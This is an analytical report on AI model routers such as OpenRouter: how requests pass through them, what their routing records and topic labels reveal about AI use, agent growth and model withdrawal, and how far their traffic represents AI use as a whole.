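# Model routers as sources of evidence and points of control for AI safety

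## What a model router is and where it sits

A model router is a service that receives a request for an AI model and forwards it to one of several models, or to one of several companies that run the same model. Its customers are mostly programmers. Someone building a chatbot or a coding assistant can connect it once, to the router, instead of opening accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a dozen smaller firms. OpenRouter, which started in early 2023, is the largest router open to the public.

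Routers matter for AI safety because they carry requests to many competing AI companies. A company that trains models can observe how people use its own models but sees little of how they use its rivals'. A router's records could show how people use AI across the market. Because requests pass through the router's computers, its operator could also refuse them, screen them or keep copies. How useful these records and controls would be depends first on who holds which data, and when.

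### Why routers exist

The companies that train models (developers) each have their own programming interface, with a separate account and bill and small differences in format. A router puts one interface in front of all of them. OpenRouter accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a program written for OpenAI's models can usually switch to OpenRouter by changing an address and a password. In a demonstration for Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, a reporter took less than 30 seconds to start using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek through TrustedRouter, a smaller competitor to OpenRouter.

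Cost seems to drive most of the recent growth. DeepSeek and several other developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, and many companies now run these models as a business. A company that runs a model and returns its answers is called an inference provider, whether or not it developed the model. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) explains that when a program asks OpenRouter for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the request goes to one of about 20 companies, most of them obscure. These companies compete on price, but they are not interchangeable. On OpenRouter's test board for September 7, 2026, DeepSeek's own service answered 90% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, while DigitalOcean, which runs the same weights, answered 75% correctly.

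A program that relies on a single inference provider stops working when that provider runs out of capacity. A router can resend the request to another provider. Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, replaced its own router with OpenRouter's in November 2026. According to its announcement, quoted by the Japanese news site らぼまる in *Hugging Face、OpenRouterと連携 オープンウェイト運用強化* (2026), the change reduced capacity errors by 46%. OpenRouter measured this itself, and the figure compares a newer router with an older one, not with having no router at all.

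### The path of one request

Moustafa runs Olly, an AI assistant that people text through Apple's iMessage. Roughly a third of its 18 million messages so far have gone to open-weight models through OpenRouter. Suppose someone asks an assistant like this about a rash.

The message reaches the application's server first. The application's operator has the text, knows the user by a phone number or an account, and collects any subscription fee. The server also stores a key, a secret string that identifies the application's account with the router and authorizes spending from it. Before forwarding the message, the server usually adds its own instructions and some of the earlier conversation, so the forwarded text is longer than what the user typed and may reveal more.

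All of that text goes to the router, and OpenRouter can read it. It screens requests in transit for child sexual abuse material, even when the customer has asked for zero data retention (a policy of not routinely storing prompts or responses after processing). It also sorts a small sample of prompts into categories for its rankings. Not every router has to work this way. Joseph Perla, the founder of TrustedRouter, told Axios that his service encrypts requests end to end.

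OpenRouter has much less information about the user's identity. Its customer is the maker of the application, who signed up with a Google or GitHub account or a cryptocurrency wallet and bought credits in advance. The person with the rash has no account there. Under the scheme in OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, the application may attach an identifier for each of its users. OpenRouter computes a hash from the identifier, a scrambled code that does not reveal the original, and passes on only the hash.

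The router next chooses an endpoint, which is one model as served by one inference provider, with its own price and data policy. It drops the endpoints that break the customer's rules, for example those whose providers OpenRouter lists as ones that may train on prompts, and ranks the rest. It then replaces the application's key with OpenRouter's own and sends the request under OpenRouter's account with the inference provider.

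The inference provider also needs the text, because it has to compute the answer. It bills OpenRouter, and can tell OpenRouter's customers apart only by the hash and whatever the text reveals. OpenAI recommends but does not require that its customers send hashed identifiers like this. One reason it gives in *Safety best practices* is that one user's misuse is then less likely to disrupt access for the whole organisation, which for a router means all its customers. What the provider does with the text afterwards depends on its data policy and whether it follows that policy. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three providers after security researchers raised doubts about whether they were following theirs.

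The model's developer may play no part in handling a request. If DigitalOcean runs DeepSeek's model to answer a user's question, DeepSeek receives no text or identifier, and usually no money. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, either runs the model itself or has a contract with the cloud company that does.

The answer returns through the router, which counts the tokens (units of text, often parts of words, used to measure and bill model use) and deducts the price from the customer's credits. The router also stores metadata for every request, such as the token counts and the time taken. This metadata does not include the text. If the first provider fails, the router tries another, so two or three companies may receive the text of a question that only one of them answers.

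### Routers and their neighbours

The industry uses its terms loosely. Stripe, the payments company, calls OpenRouter a "gateway", and Frontier's *Rent the Models. Own the Rules* (2026), a guide for corporate technology buyers, profiles 56 products across the whole range. The most useful question about any of these products is whose account it uses to send requests to the inference provider.

| Service | What it does with a request | Account used at the inference provider | Example |
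|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace router | Sells the public access to many developers' models under one account | The router company's | OpenRouter |
| Gateway | Forwards requests from one organisation's own staff and applications, under that organisation's rules | The organisation's | LiteLLM |
| Cloud model catalogue | Offers many developers' models inside one company's cloud | None; the cloud company is normally the inference provider | Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI |
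| Automatic model selector | Picks a model to suit each query | That of whichever service it runs inside | A rule that sends easy questions to a small model |
| Relay | Resells access without authorisation | One that the relay has no right to resell | The "shadow APIs" of some research papers |
| Inference provider | Runs the model and returns the answer | None; the path ends here | DigitalOcean, io.net |

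Marketplace routers and gateways run much the same software but differ in where their records collect. *OpenRouter Data Driven Routing Moat*, investor research from Sacra, compares LiteLLM, a gateway, with OpenRouter, a marketplace router. LiteLLM gives a company's engineers routing and logging, but the data stays inside each customer's installation. OpenRouter handles the transaction itself, so it can compare speed, reliability and cost across its whole network and use the results in its routing. Sacra is interested in this as a commercial advantage, but it also makes a marketplace router the more promising source of evidence about AI use, because each gateway customer holds its own logs and no one is in a position to combine them.

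Cloud catalogues such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI look like routers to customers, who can use many models through one account. OpenRouter treats them as inference providers and lists their endpoints alongside those of the model developers, so the same Claude model may be available from Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

The automatic selector causes the most confusion because people also call it routing. It sends simple queries to a small, cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, according to priorities the customer has set. It is a function that can sit almost anywhere on the path, including inside an application or a developer's own product. In much of a marketplace router's work, however, the customer names the model and the router decides only whose computers will run it.

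### Two hard cases

Large customers often have their own contracts with inference providers and want to keep them. With bring-your-own-key (BYOK), the customer gives the router its API key for the provider, and the router uses that key to forward requests. In *OpenRouter BYOK*, the inference provider io.net explains that it serves the request and bills the customer directly at its own rates, while OpenRouter still does the routing. According to OpenRouter's *Bring your own API Keys*, the router stores the customer's key in encrypted form and charges 5% of what the same use would normally have cost, after a monthly allowance of $25,000 for pay-as-you-go customers. A pay-as-you-go customer with $100,000 of such use in a month would owe OpenRouter $3,750.

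BYOK requests are still router traffic because their text passes through the router, even though they travel under the customer's own account, as they would through a gateway. An earlier version of the same documentation, OpenRouter's *BYOK*, tells customers to look up failed requests in OpenRouter's activity records, which list the response from each provider tried. With BYOK, however, the provider knows which company it is dealing with, and the router no longer handles the main payment.

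OpenRouter also cannot read the customer's contract with the provider, so if the customer declares that its provider account has zero data retention, OpenRouter accepts this without checking.

The arrangement can also change during a request. If the customer's key fails, OpenRouter by default retries under its own account, which makes OpenRouter the provider's customer again. Ramp's *Bring your own key* describes the same default for Ramp's router. Customers who want to stay on their own contract have to turn the fallback off. They can also leave the router and use the same key directly with the provider, which makes them harder for the router to retain than customers who have only OpenRouter credits.

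The other hard case is a router that forwards to another router. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* was already a router that let programmers reach many inference providers with a single Hugging Face access token. On November 16, 2026, Hugging Face stopped choosing the provider with its own software and began sending its language-model requests to OpenRouter, which distributes them among more than 80 providers (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces to make open-weight models easy*).

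Both companies still fit the definition because each receives and forwards requests. Hugging Face has the user's account and issues the token. OpenRouter makes the routing decision, unless the user has named a provider, and also receives the text. Unless Hugging Face passes identifiers along, OpenRouter can tell only that a request came from Hugging Face. Adding the two companies' usage figures together would count these requests twice. OpenRouter's later position gives it more control, because it can stop any request sent through it, while Hugging Face can stop only those from its own users.

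Small versions of this are probably common. The productivity application Raycast lets users enter their own keys for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but Raycast's *Bring your own key* explains that the requests still run through Raycast's servers, which handle fallbacks and differences between interfaces. Raycast is a router for those requests, though few of its users would think of it as one.

### OpenRouter's size and ownership

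OpenRouter (2026) reported handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day, from over 400 models, for over 10 million developers and companies when it announced its sale to Stripe on August 19, 2026. It said volume had grown at least tenfold every year. Split evenly, that traffic would be about a million tokens a day per customer. This is more than a person could type, so much of it must come from software that sends long documents or works through tasks in many steps.

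OpenRouter's undated homepage has slightly newer numbers, claiming more than 300 trillion tokens a month, the same rate as in August, and more than 500 models from over 80 providers. The page also gives two user counts, one of over 10 million and another of 4.2 million in a description of the applications built on the service. All of these figures are the company's own, and the two counts evidently define "users" differently. The token totals look more reliable because OpenRouter bills by them.

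Alex Atallah, the chief executive, previously co-founded OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. According to a Bloomberg report in Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter's investors include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and CapitalG, an investment arm of Google's parent company, so a developer whose models compete for OpenRouter's traffic has had a financial interest in it. Jack Marks of Contrary Research listed 100 employees in October 2026, which is small for the firm's traffic.

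Stripe did not disclose what it agreed to pay for OpenRouter. Fortune reports more than $7 billion, The Stack's *Stripe acquires OpenRouter, setting up a battle for AI routing business* cites a New York Times figure of $7.5 billion, and Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026) gives a higher figure still. Months earlier, investors had reportedly valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion. In August OpenRouter expected the deal to close within weeks and promised that no parent company would influence its routing. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for roughly $13 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Nvidia Buys the 'Home Shelf' of Open AI, Hugging Face*. If both sales go through, a request that starts at Hugging Face will pass from a subsidiary of Nvidia to a subsidiary of Stripe before any model answers it.

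Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* calls OpenRouter "a strategic control point" in the commercial sense of a place where businesses select, measure and pay for AI. This position also has two possible uses for safety, and a router could be good for one and poor for the other. A router is a source of evidence to the extent that its records support sound conclusions about how people use AI across competing developers. It is a chokepoint to the extent that most traffic has to pass through it, so that its operator can observe or stop that traffic.

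## What routing records reveal about how AI is used

Most of OpenRouter's published statistics come from its routing records, the metadata it stores for every request. Its figures on what people ask about come from a small sample of prompts, which a classifier sorts by topic based on their opening lines. The routing records are stronger evidence because they are complete and don't depend on a classifier that can mislabel prompts.

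### What a record contains

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) describes the records in the most detail. Its authors work at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenRouter investor. The table lists the main fields and the account details that OpenRouter can attach to them.

| Field | What analysts can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How fast use is growing, and how long a program waits between requests | Whether a person or a schedule set off the request |
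| Model and inference provider | Which models customers choose, and which companies run them | How safe the model is, and whether the provider really ran it |
| Tokens in and out | Workload and cost | How many people took part, or how much the answer mattered |
| Speed, streaming and cancellation | How well an endpoint performs | Why a user gave up |
| Tool use | Whether the model called outside software, such as a web search | What that software then did |
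| Billing location | The country of the account that pays | The country of the person asking |
| Account and API key | How one customer's or one program's behaviour changes over months | Who is behind the key |

Token counts are the most quoted field and the easiest to misread, because developers split text into tokens differently. OpenRouter's *Data API*, the documentation for its public datasets, warns that the counts come from each provider's own method, so a billion Anthropic tokens and a billion DeepSeek tokens are different amounts of text.

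Agents make the totals even harder to interpret. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, calling software tools and usually rereading the history of the task at each step. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), nearly 70% of the tokens in an average agent request come from a cache, which means the provider has already processed the same text. A rising token total is only weak evidence that people are asking for more things, though it is good evidence that computers are doing more work.

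Outsiders get a reduced version of these records. Anyone with an OpenRouter key can download daily token totals for the 50 most used models, going back to January 1, 2025, with all other models combined in one row. OpenRouter also publishes totals for applications that are not hidden or private, and each task's share of the past week's traffic. It removes private models and zero-data-retention traffic before publishing anything. It does not release account-level records, which would show individual customers moving from model to model.

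### How OpenRouter labels topics

For the 2025 study, OpenRouter drew a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses. It sent up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to Google Cloud's text classifier, which returned one or more subject headings, such as "/Computers & Electronics/Programming", each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. OpenRouter discarded headings that scored below 0.5. Aubakirova and colleagues then sorted the remaining headings into about a dozen broad categories. Their analysis used only these labels, and they never had access to the prompts.

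A thousand characters of English is roughly 250 tokens, and the average prompt in late 2025 ran to more than 6,000 tokens, so the classifier typically processed about 4% of the text. That portion was also unrepresentative, because a prompt often opens with the application's standing instructions and the user's question comes later. For many requests, the labels may therefore describe the application better than the question. For example, if someone asks a character in a roleplay application how to treat a burn, the label will probably be "roleplay".

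The results also depend on choices made in the sorting. In the PDF of the study, Aubakirova and colleagues include Google's "Adult" heading in the roleplay category, where it accounts for 15.4% of tokens. In the web version, they list it as a separate category.

The two versions also differ on consent. According to the PDF, OpenRouter samples only customers who opt in to sharing, and they get a discount in return. The web version's account of the classifier has no such passage. According to OpenRouter's current documentation, however, the company samples a small number of prompts for categorization and, if the customer has not opted in, stores the category anonymously, with no link to the account. Opting in grants a separate and much broader permission to use the customer's full prompts and responses to improve the product, in exchange for a 1% discount.

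The paper probably confused two programmes, though OpenRouter may also have changed its practice. The difference matters for privacy because, under the current policy, a customer who has declined to share data may still have a few prompts run through a classifier. It also affects the statistics, because a sample of volunteers would cover only customers willing to share their data for a small discount, who are probably hobbyists more often than law firms. The anonymous sample of all customers is better evidence, but it is collected with less consent.

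OpenRouter has since replaced the classifier with an AI model that runs under a zero-data-retention policy. The labels now describe tasks, such as code generation, web search or summarization, instead of subjects, so a trend line that joins the 2025 and 2026 categories would compare two different measurements. The published shares exclude traffic that the classifier could not categorize.

### The 100-trillion-token study

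The 2025 study is still the most detailed public account of router traffic. Aubakirova and colleagues analysed metadata for billions of requests, mostly from November 3, 2024 to November 30, 2025. The topic labels cover a shorter period because OpenRouter began labelling consistently only in May 2025. The study is best read as a description of that one year, because the traffic has changed so much since.

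Its best-known finding is that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by late November. The 11% figure is less reliable because it predates consistent labelling. The 50% figure measures tokens rather than requests. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones, so half of the tokens would correspond to about 20% to 25% of requests, and most requests in 2025 were probably not for code.

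Roleplay, which covers games, interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters, accounted for about 52% of tokens on open-weight models. The researchers had expected more office work. Open-weight models had about a third of all tokens by then, so roleplay on these models was roughly a sixth of OpenRouter's total. Roleplay's share varied a lot between developers. More than two-thirds of DeepSeek's traffic was often roleplay, casual chat or entertainment, while over 80% of Anthropic's was programming and technology.

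Closed models' share of roleplay tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by the autumn. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open-weight models for roleplay because their content filters are looser. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that some users choose a model for its weak safeguards. But they did not test any filters, and open-weight models were also much cheaper, which matters to people who chat for hours.

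Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13.0% over the year, slightly below the 13.7% for open-weight models from elsewhere. Most of the growth came in the second half of the year, so the average doesn't show the trend.

The study also tracked signs that people were using AI for longer tasks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, went from a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 to more than half. That share includes every token these models handled, regardless of how much they reasoned. Tool calls also rose, at first on a few models from OpenAI and Anthropic and later on many more. The study counted a request only if it ended with the model calling a tool. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, with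 almost all of the growth coming from programming. The researchers inferred from these signs that agents were coming to dominate usage, but they could not yet identify agents directly.

### The newest figures

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers the twelve months to November 2026. In that period the company handled 3.13 quadrillion tokens in 209 billion requests, 25 times as many tokens as in the year before. The 2025 study had described a balance with open-weight models at roughly 30% of tokens, but their share rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026.

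OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to December 7, 2026 show that traffic has become concentrated. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 77.8 trillion tokens, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. Seven of the ten models come from Chinese developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fourth with 9.82 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ranked sixth with 7.44 trillion. Nvidia's only entry, a free version, ranked ninth. The list turns over quickly. Only three of these models were in the top ten in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) for mid-September, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna led.

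Models rank very differently by spending than by tokens. Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of customers' spending on OpenRouter. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, found that Chinese models had led American ones in weekly tokens for 30 consecutive weeks. Yet in the largest category of programming work, writing new code, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending and DeepSeek's top model 5.2%. Across all tasks, software accounted for 40.2% of spending, data processing for 20.8% and creative work for 6.3%.

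The ranking by tokens is the better guide to how widely a model's flaws could spread, because a cheap model can produce many flawed answers while accounting for little spending. Spending is probably a better indicator of which models customers trust with work they care about.

### How fast agents are spreading

Routing records provide better evidence about the use of agents than about any other topic that matters for safety. Agents matter because they act with less supervision than chatbots, often on files, websites and other people's systems. They leave a recognizable pattern in the metadata, so they can be identified without reading their text.

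OpenRouter scores each API key from 0 to 1 based on seven signals, including how often its requests lead to tool calls, the time between requests and the number of turns in its conversations. Keys scoring 0.5 or more count as agentic, those below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed. By this measure, agentic keys accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. They overtook human keys on February 6, 2026. 凤凰网 reported that by August they accounted for about five times as many tokens as human keys. By late November, they accounted for more than eight times as many.

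The pace of that change is hard to explain away, but its size depends on whether it is measured in tokens, requests or spending. In November, agentic keys made only 21% of requests but accounted for 54% of spending. The shares differ because agentic requests are longer, averaging 86,200 tokens in October compared with about 3,500 for human requests. "Four-fifths of AI use is now agents" is therefore a fair summary of the token figures but not of the request figures.

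Some of the supporting numbers are also partly circular. OpenRouter reports that agentic keys used a tool in 80% of requests and human keys in 1%, but tool use is one of the signals it uses to sort keys into the two groups. A gap like this would appear wherever the company set the cutoff. OpenRouter also points out that a score describes how a key behaves, so a person could still be closely supervising an agentic key. One key may also serve thousands of people.

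The application rankings give some detail about what kind of agents these are. In mid-September, the most used application among those that allow tracking was Hermes Agent, an open-source agent that runs persistently, remembers earlier sessions and can schedule its own tasks. Most of the others in the top ten were coding agents. OpenClaw, in eighth place, connects to its user's messaging apps, runs commands and sends emails. A regulator deciding which agents to test first could reasonably start with this list. However, the list doesn't show how often these agents do damage, because a record of a tool call looks the same whether the tool read a file or deleted it.

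### Which weakly safeguarded models people use

To answer this, an analyst needs data on the use of each model and the strength of its safeguards. Routing records supply only the usage data, so the safeguard data has to come from safety tests. The records identify the model and the inference provider, so an analyst can match them to test results fairly precisely, down to the individual endpoint where the tests allow it.

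Safety testing is more practical because traffic is concentrated in a few models. OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. If the total was similar a week or so later, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 alone handled about 31% of it. A good safety test of that model would cover the same share of traffic, and tests of the top ten models would cover more than half.

The open-weight share measures how much traffic goes to models whose safeguards someone could remove, whether or not anyone has. The 78% figure is therefore not in itself cause for alarm, and tests are still needed to find out how strong the safeguards are. Open weights mean only that anyone can download and alter the model. A developer may have trained an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, an inference provider may add its own filters, and a closed model may have poor safeguards.

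Safety researchers would most like to count the use of model versions altered to refuse nothing. These are probably niche products, and the public data groups all models outside the daily top 50 into an "other" row. OpenRouter has the figures for the altered models it hosts. No router has records of people who download such a model and run it at home. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge this gap for small models generally.

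### Models without a named developer

Some models appear on routers under invented names before their developers announce them. One of these, Tinsel Alpha, processed 686 billion tokens on OpenRouter in its first week, the week to December 7, 2026. OpenRouter listed its author as "stealth". A year earlier, the most used model on the service, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, had processed fewer tokens in a week, at 652 billion.

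Some of these models become heavily used. According to Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026), a company blog, the Chinese electronics firm Xiaomi first offered its MiMo-V2-Pro as "Hunter Alpha". By the start of April, the model led the rankings under its own name, with 4.65 trillion tokens a week.

Developers presumably release models anonymously through routers to test them on real work without the developer's reputation affecting how people judge the answers. Customers then send text to a company they cannot identify, so they cannot look up its safety tests or work out which country's laws apply to it. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw can report it to the developer only through the router.

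OpenRouter almost certainly knows who developed such a model, since it has to send the requests somewhere. A router may therefore be one of the few places where a government could learn that a developer has put an unannounced model into wide use. The public figures show how much the model is used, but not who developed it. They also list the model under two names, so anyone who wants its total use has to discover that both names belong to the same model.

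### How quickly users leave a withdrawn model

If a developer discovered that a model helps people make weapons and asked everyone to stop using it, routing records could help show how users responded. The records give the number of tokens the model processed each day, and account-level versions would show which model each customer used next.

The closest published evidence concerns models that customers were free to keep using. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model and counted how many were active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. In a few, including people who first tried Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, about 40% were still using the model five months later. The researchers think this model was the first that could do these users' particular job, and that the users had built their software around it.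 Some groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again, which suggests people had tried alternatives and come back.

Some users keep using an older model even after its developer releases a better version. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash 1017 in October 2026, but in the week to December 7 the older V4.1 Flash still processed 13 trillion tokens, enough for second place and down only 3% from the week before. In one edition of its weekly data newsletter, OpenRouter asks why some people still use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

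This evidence suggests that a substantial group would keep using a model after being asked to stop, at least if people had built products on it. It is less informative about a forced withdrawal. If the developer of a closed model shuts it down, use falls to zero that day regardless of what customers want, and the remaining question is which model they choose instead. If the model has open weights, dozens of inference providers may continue to offer it, and the daily totals would measure how many customers took the warning seriously.

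An outsider could use the public data to see most customers leave a model, but could not count those who stayed. Once a model drops out of the daily top 50, its remaining use is combined with that of other models in the "other" row. The customers who stayed may be the people a regulator most wants to know about. Aggregate totals also cannot show whether the customers who left one model are the same ones who arrived at another. OpenRouter could answer both questions from its own records without reading any prompts.

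### How often people seek dangerous help

Routing records are close to useless for showing how AI is used, because a request for help with a nerve agent and one for help with a chemistry exam can have the same model, length, time and cost.

The topic labels are not much better. The 2025 study reported no category for dangerous requests. Its health category mixes medical research, counselling, treatment advice and diagnosis, and 80.4% of the tokens in its science category concerned machine learning and AI. Finer subject headings would not solve the problem, because a heading such as computer security would cover both people defending networks and people breaking into them. A classifier will also usually label a dangerous request hidden in a story or a coding task as fiction or programming, especially if it reads only the first 1,000 characters.

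If OpenRouter had labelled 0.25% of its 209 billion requests in the past year, it would have had about 520 million labelled prompts. That sample would be large enough to contain around 500 dangerous prompts even if only one in a million was dangerous. A classifier that checks the whole prompt for danger is missing. It would also have to be very accurate, because a false alarm on one prompt in a thousand would flag about half a million innocent prompts along with the 500 dangerous ones.

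### Who uses the data

OpenRouter lists the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US federal standards agency NIST, among the institutions that rely on its data. According to OpenRouter, CAISI cited 97.5 million API requests within four weeks as a measure of a model's adoption. OpenRouter does not name the model in its list.

CAISI's use of the data is sensible because a government deciding which foreign models to examine needs to know whether anyone uses them, and a count of requests is direct evidence that software is calling a model. The count cannot show how many people are behind the requests or how risky the requests are, but nothing in OpenRouter's description suggests that CAISI used it to estimate either.

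Economists at MIT and Boston University built a dataset of each model's daily use to study how customers switch between models and how often they use several at once. Of the work on OpenRouter's list, theirs comes closest to research on withdrawn models, although they were studying demand. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, cited the 2025 study in a report on whether countries can control their own AI. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published a chart called *AI use on OpenRouter* (2026).

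These are mostly questions about markets, and token totals are fairly good evidence for answering them, as long as readers remember that the sample is small. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, estimates that the company handles about 1% of the world's AI traffic, according to 凤凰网. Safety researchers who need account-level records cannot get them from the public datasets. OpenRouter invites researchers, journalists and institutions to propose collaborations and decides which to accept.

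## How far router traffic represents AI use as a whole

Chris Clark estimates that OpenRouter handles about 1% of the world's AI traffic. Even if he is right, that traffic could be very unlike the rest, because customers decide for themselves whether to use OpenRouter, often for reasons that also affect which models they use and what they use them for. Opinion polls can work with much smaller samples because pollsters choose whom to ask.

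OpenRouter's traffic is better described as a partial view of AI use than as a representative sample, though how much the gaps matter depends on the question. In the limitations section of their 100-trillion-token study, Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that the data offers "only a partial view" and leaves out enterprise use, locally hosted models and closed internal systems. This contradicts their introduction, which calls the data a "representative cross-section" of how people use models. OpenRouter has been similarly inconsistent, acknowledging in its 2026 study that it "isn't the whole market" while calling the dataset "authoritative" on its data page.

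### Representative of what

Data represent a population on a given question if analyzing them yields roughly the same answer as analyzing the whole population would. "AI use" could mean at least four populations: all tokens, all requests, all users, or all spending. Agentic keys account for about four-fifths of OpenRouter's tokens but only a fifth of its requests, so even a perfect sample would yield different estimates of agents' share of AI use depending on whether tokens or requests were counted.

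Whether to measure AI use in tokens, requests or people depends on the purpose. Planning electricity supply requires token counts, because tokens track computing work. Request counts are more useful for assessing the risk of agents taking harmful actions, because an agent usually makes a new request for each step. Estimating how many people ask AI for medical advice requires a count of people, which a router does not have.

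### How much of the total OpenRouter carries

No one publishes a world total for any of these, so the practical method is to divide OpenRouter's volume by that of one large company. *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a total of 790 trillion tokens for October, or about 25.5 trillion a day. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API, through which programs use its models, was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by late October. That is about 46 trillion a day, so OpenRouter's traffic was about 55% as large.

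This ratio is not a market share, because Google's figure leaves out its consumer products and includes the requests that OpenRouter sends to Google's models. The two companies may also count tokens differently. OpenRouter was growing so fast that using September's volume instead of October's lowers the ratio to about 42%. OpenRouter's own totals also disagree slightly. Its 2026 study gives 182 trillion tokens for the week of November 9, while the growth rate in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) implies about 194 trillion for the same week. It seems plausible that OpenRouter's volume was equal to anywhere from a third to three-quarters of Google's API traffic.

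The evidence for OpenAI and Microsoft is older. In May 2026, Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* put OpenRouter's volume at 20–40% of OpenAI's and probably more than half that of Microsoft's model catalogue, Azure Foundry. Menlo has invested in OpenRouter, so it has an interest in large ratios. Six months earlier, when they released their study, Aubakirova and colleagues compared OpenRouter's "more than 1 trillion" tokens a day with 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API, or about 12%. OpenRouter later gave a figure of 0.77 trillion a day for the first week of December 2025, which would lower the ratio to 9%.

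Router traffic covers a much smaller share of AI use when measured by requests or spending. For requests, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues that OpenAI helped to produce, put ChatGPT's traffic at about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. For spending, Menlo Ventures estimates in *2026* (2026) that businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI this year.

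Estimates of total customer spending through OpenRouter have to come from outsiders. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates the company's annual revenue as of July. If OpenRouter keeps about 5% of what customers spend, $140 million in revenue implies that they were spending about $2.8 billion a year. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), which multiplies each inference provider's tokens by observed prices, implies spending of about $6.2 billion a year in late August and about $9 billion in late November.

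| Population | OpenRouter | Yardstick | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 25.5 trillion a day, October 2026 | Google's API, about 46 trillion a day | About 55% |
| Requests | 573 million a day, average over the past year | ChatGPT, about 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025 | About 22% |
| Users | Over 10 million customers, by its own count | Gemini app, over 1 billion a month | About 1% |
| Spending | $2.8–9 billion a year | Business spending on AI, $177 billion | About 1.5–5% |

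All four ratios are rough. The second overstates OpenRouter's share, because ChatGPT has grown since July 2025 and an agent may make a hundred requests for a task where a person would send a single message. The user ratio compares individual people with OpenRouter's customers, some of whom run applications with thousands of users. The denominator in the last row includes more than payments for models, so OpenRouter's share of model spending alone would be higher.

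These figures are hard to reconcile with Clark's 1%. Even at the 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenRouter reported in August, a 1% share would imply a world total of a quadrillion tokens a day, more than 20 times the October traffic of Google's API. That is possible if consumer apps, search engines and companies' internal systems process most of the world's tokens, but otherwise his estimate is too low.

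Coverage is also changing quickly. OpenRouter's tokens rose 37% in October, while Google's API traffic took three months to rise 40%. OpenRouter's growth therefore includes customers moving to it from elsewhere, so its 25-fold increase in a year is a poor measure of how fast AI use is growing worldwide.

### The August ranking as a test

OpenRouter's usage rankings can make a major AI company look minor. In late August 2026, Axios found no Anthropic model among the ten most used on OpenRouter, but Anthropic's revenue in the quarter that included August was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

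Much of this gap comes from ranking models by tokens. Vantage's estimates for August 26 total about 18.4 trillion tokens and $17 million of spending. Anthropic's own service and the two Amazon services that offer Claude handled only 3.7% of the tokens but received about $4.6 million, or 27% of the spending. That figure includes any spending on other companies' models, which one of the Amazon services also sells, but leaves out Claude use through Google and Microsoft. Anthropic therefore probably earned more from OpenRouter's customers than any other developer did that week, even though its models were missing from the top ten.

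The rest of the gap arises because OpenRouter handles only a small share of Claude sales. At $4.6 million a day, its customers would have spent about $420 million on Claude over the quarter, or 2.5% of Anthropic's revenue. Nearly all of the company's revenue came from subscriptions, direct contracts and cloud sales outside OpenRouter.

The ranking has since changed. In the week to December 7, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fourth, with 46% more tokens than the week before. Inference providers can lose share even faster. Vantage estimates that Tencent's share of OpenRouter's tokens fell by 34 percentage points in the seven days to November 27, from nearly half to an eighth. A single week's shares may therefore be a poor guide even to OpenRouter's own traffic.

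### Who is missing, and which way the data lean

People who use consumer apps are the largest group missing from router data. A question typed into ChatGPT or the Gemini app goes straight to OpenAI's or Google's systems. Router data therefore understate how much people use AI for everyday advice, homework and letter-writing, and how much they use models from OpenAI and Google, whose apps have the most users.

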